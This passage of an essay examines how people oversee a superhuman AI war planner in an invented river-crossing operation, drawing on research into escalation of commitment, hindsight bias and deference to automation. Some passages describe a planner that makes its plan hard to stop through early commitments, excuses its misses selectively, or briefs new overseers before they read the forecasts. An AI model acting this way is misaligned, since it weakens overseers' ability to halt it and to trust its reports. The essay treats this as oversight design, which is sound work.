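| Day 12, battalion halfway across | 80 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Day 14, battalion dug in on the far bank | 30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

On day 12, failure would be only 20 worse than halting, while success would be 180 better, so the threshold drops to 20/200, or 0.10. The overseer should have halted the operation on day 10. If nobody did, the overseer should let the battalion finish crossing, even though its prospects haven't improved. The overseer should then stop the operation on day 14, despite the successful crossing.

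A planner can therefore make its plan hard to stop by committing troops early, even if it doesn't intend to. Any plan that commits a force quickly will soon reach a point where halting looks worse than going on. Before each large commitment, the overseer should identify the last point at which the operation can halt with few losses, and schedule a decision for then. In this operation, that point comes on day 10, before the boats leave the bank. The staff can estimate the losses from halting without much help from the planner, because those losses depend on things like the number of boats and which guns can cover a withdrawal.

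"We have come too far to stop" is a sound argument if it refers to the harm that halting would cause from now on, but a mistake if it refers to losses the force has already taken.

An independent estimate of the chance of success is harder to get. Suppose that after the second miss the planner gives its new course a 0.60 chance, and the overseer takes a weighted average of that figure and the 0.16. With a threshold of 0.50, the overseer would have to give the planner's new figure a weight of at least 77 percent to justify continuing. With a threshold of 0.20, a weight of 9 percent would be enough. When the benefit of success far exceeds the harm of failure, the threshold is low, so a planner can keep an operation going even if the overseer gives its new estimate little weight. The 0.16 also comes from the planner's own filed probabilities, so an overseer who distrusts the planner should get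 a second estimate from elsewhere before using either figure.

### Adding to one's own failing choice

*Escalation of commitment* means continuing with a chosen course, or putting more into it, as results get worse. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested it on 240 business students who played a company's financial officer. The company had 10 million dollars to invest in one of two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that another officer had chosen it. All of them then saw five years of results, good or bad, and divided another 20 million dollars between the divisions. Staw concluded that bad results can make people commit more money, particularly when they made the first decision themselves.

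*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment online with 400 people and found partial support for the original finding. When the first division had done badly, people who had chosen it gave it an average of 8.4 million of the new money, and people who had inherited the choice gave it 7.0 million. When the division had done well, the averages were 11.5 million and 9.0 million.

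So bad news made people cut back, even on their own choices. People who had made the first choice themselves gave it more, but the difference was larger after good news, when they had no mistake to justify, so they may simply have still liked what they had picked. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers. However, they left out a step in which Staw's students explained their first choice in writing, so their result may not apply to a commander who has had to defend a plan to a staff.

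The evidence that past spending encourages more spending is broader. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of over 160 studies that found strong evidence of this link. But *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that most escalation experiments use hypothetical scenarios, and that almost none have tested personal responsibility with real consequences. Using the methods of experimental economics, Martens and Orzen (2021) found in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves.

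An army therefore shouldn't assume that a commander will send in more troops out of pride. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, the difference after bad results was 1.4 million dollars out of 20 million, which could decide a close case but probably not an obvious one. The experiment was about company divisions, so it can't show whether casualties would make a commander more anxious to stop or more determined that the losses should achieve something. There is also a social reason to persist, since observers tend to trust people who stick with a failing commitment more than people who drop it.

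### Misses that look foreseeable afterwards

An overseer also has to recognize that a miss was surprising. *Hindsight bias* makes this harder, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) demonstrated this with examples that included Britain's war against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. Students read a short account of the war and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of the other groups also read that one of the outcomes had happened, though for most of them this was false.

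English-speaking students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. Across all the events Fischhoff used, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses.

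In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the increase was still 9.2 points. He also describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

Hindsight bias would help a planner that claims to have foreseen a setback. The planner gave the bridge a 0.10 chance of staying in enemy hands. If hindsight adds about ten percentage points, that outcome will seem to have had a one-in-five chance, and the overseer may remember having doubted all along that the bridge would be captured. The planner's claim will then sound like common sense. Hindsight can also make an overseer too harsh, by making ordinary bad luck look like something any competent planner should have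 foreseen.

Hindsight bias hasn't always replicated. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures, one in 2025. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the original paper, still treats the bias as real and calls it a form of overconfidence, since people who find the past unsurprising may underestimate how much they have left to learn. An overseer doesn't have to settle this, because anyone who looks up the filed forecast will see 0.90 for taking the bridge, whatever they remember.

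Experts who remember a failed forecast often defend it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he described how they reacted when those predictions did not come true. Some said that the forecast was right but early, that an outside shock had upset it, or that it had almost come true. For example, experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point out that the hard-liners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others admitted the error but argued that it had been the safer mistake to make.

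Any of these defenses can be true, but they were suspicious because experts used them selectively. Experts whose forecasts had come true seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. An overseer can check for this by asking the planner which of its successes depended on luck. If a late convoy explains why the force missed the bridge, some of the objectives it took on time must have depended on convoys that happened to be early, and a planner that never mentions those is making excuses. The overseer should also ask the commander, who recommended the plan and may be glad to hear that it almost worked.

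### Deferring to the machine

People may also continue with a plan because they trust the machine more than what they observe themselves. In an Army War College game about the Pacific on July 18, 2025, a team that had started without an AI system was allowed to use one and immediately asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the players realized this thirty minutes into the game, but one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to adjust and nearly lost.

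This is a single anecdote about one remark, so it can't show how often officers defer in this way. But the players had already found the flaw by themselves, and their reluctance to act on it delayed them. With a superhuman plan, an officer who thought there was a flaw would have more reason to doubt their own judgment, because the planner would usually know more.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) offers more systematic and more encouraging evidence. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were less prone to follow the algorithm too readily than 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task, and their trust in it was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience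 with AI may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered from a single course, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

The cadets' task was also easier to judge than a campaign. They gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so they could compare the two. An overseer can do the same by writing down, before reading the planner's day 10 report, whether the operation seems to be succeeding and what would change that view. The note won't be as good as the planner's analysis, but it will show how much the report changed the overseer's mind.

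Other recent research is less reassuring. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports a 2026 study from the Wharton business school in which people relied on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender." In a Princeton study from the same year, talking to a popular chatbot made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. An overseer who questions the planner at length may likewise become more confident without learning anything.

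A planner's good record is a reason to trust it, but it could also make overseers slower to notice a failing operation. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people wrongly deferred more often to automation that was always highly accurate than to automation whose accuracy varied. Pfaff reports a similar argument, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because occasional failures keep people alert. An army could measure this effect by planting a few failing plans among the good ones in exercises and recording who halts them and when.

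Distrust of the machine can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Officers trained only to doubt the machine could halt plans that were working.

### A rule fixed beforehand or a judgment on the day

A *stopping rule* is a condition, set in advance, under which the overseer halts the plan. In the invented operation, the rule might be "Halt before any river crossing if the filed forecasts give a chance of success below 0.20."

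The case for a rule is that the overseer writes it before having anything to defend. A 1992 comparison of techniques found that setting minimum targets, and changing policy if the project missed them, was among the most effective ways to reduce commitment to a losing course. Judging people by how they made a decision instead of by its result also seemed to work, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed 2021 attempt to replicate the effects of that kind of accountability. Overseers would be unwise to rely heavily on the finding about targets until it has been replicated.

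About one in six of the operations that the rule halts at 0.16 would have succeeded. Nobody will know which ones, so a commander whose operation was halted can always claim that victory was a week away. A halt that looks premature could also change how willing an overseer is to halt the next operation. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having abandoned a promising project affects later escalation of commitment differently from having persisted with a failing one.

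The stakes can also change after the rule is written. Suppose B and L were equal at the start, which makes the threshold 0.50, and on day 7 the forward brigade starts to run out of food. If this doubles B, the value of opening the route, the threshold falls to 0.33. An overseer who puts the chance of success at 0.40 should then continue, even though the original rule would have required a halt.

Overseers who use their judgment on the day can take account of such news, but they can also find it whenever they want to. A reasonable compromise is to follow the rule unless a named person overrides it in writing. That person would have to state which figure has changed (the chance of success, the gain or the loss) and cite a source other than the planner. A report that the forward brigade has four days of food left would qualify, but a statement that the planner is confident in the new crossing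 would not.

Where even this is too rigid, the overseer can at least set in advance when to decide. In several experiments, including some with a task based on poker, people who had planned to pause and deliberate at a critical moment were less likely to stick with a failing course. The wording of the order may also matter. After bad news, people tend to want to act, and they persist more when continuing looks like action and stopping looks like inaction. An overseer may therefore find it easier to order "withdraw to the south bank and fortify it by nightfall" than "do not proceed."

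### An overseer who did not approve the plan

The decision to stop could go to an officer who had no part in approving the plan. If people favor their own choices, that officer should find it easier to halt the plan. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* tested this idea in a working organization instead of a classroom and found conditional support for giving the later decision to a different person. A later experimental test had mixed results, according to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

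Earlier losses can still influence an officer who is new to the operation. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* found that people were more likely to persist with a task after a partner had put effort into it, even though they had chosen nothing themselves. They also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decision. An officer who takes over on day 10 will know about the 150 casualties and will probably announce any halt to people who served beside those casualties. It might help if the officer sent the superior a private recommendation before discussing it with the staff.

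The commander who approved the plan knows the ground, the units and what the superior really wants, and may judge what would be lost by halting much better than a newcomer. A newcomer may also be too quick to stop, since abandoning a predecessor's plan does little harm to their reputation. So it seems better to divide the work than to replace the commander. An officer who didn't approve the plan could calculate the chance of success and report whether the stopping rule applies. The commander would estimate what would be lost by halting and could argue for going on, but if the two disagreed, their superior would decide.

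That officer should start on day 1. An officer who arrives on day 10 has to catch up quickly, and the fastest way is to ask the planner for a briefing. By then the planner will have an explanation ready for both misses, and the officer will hear it before reading any of the forecasts.
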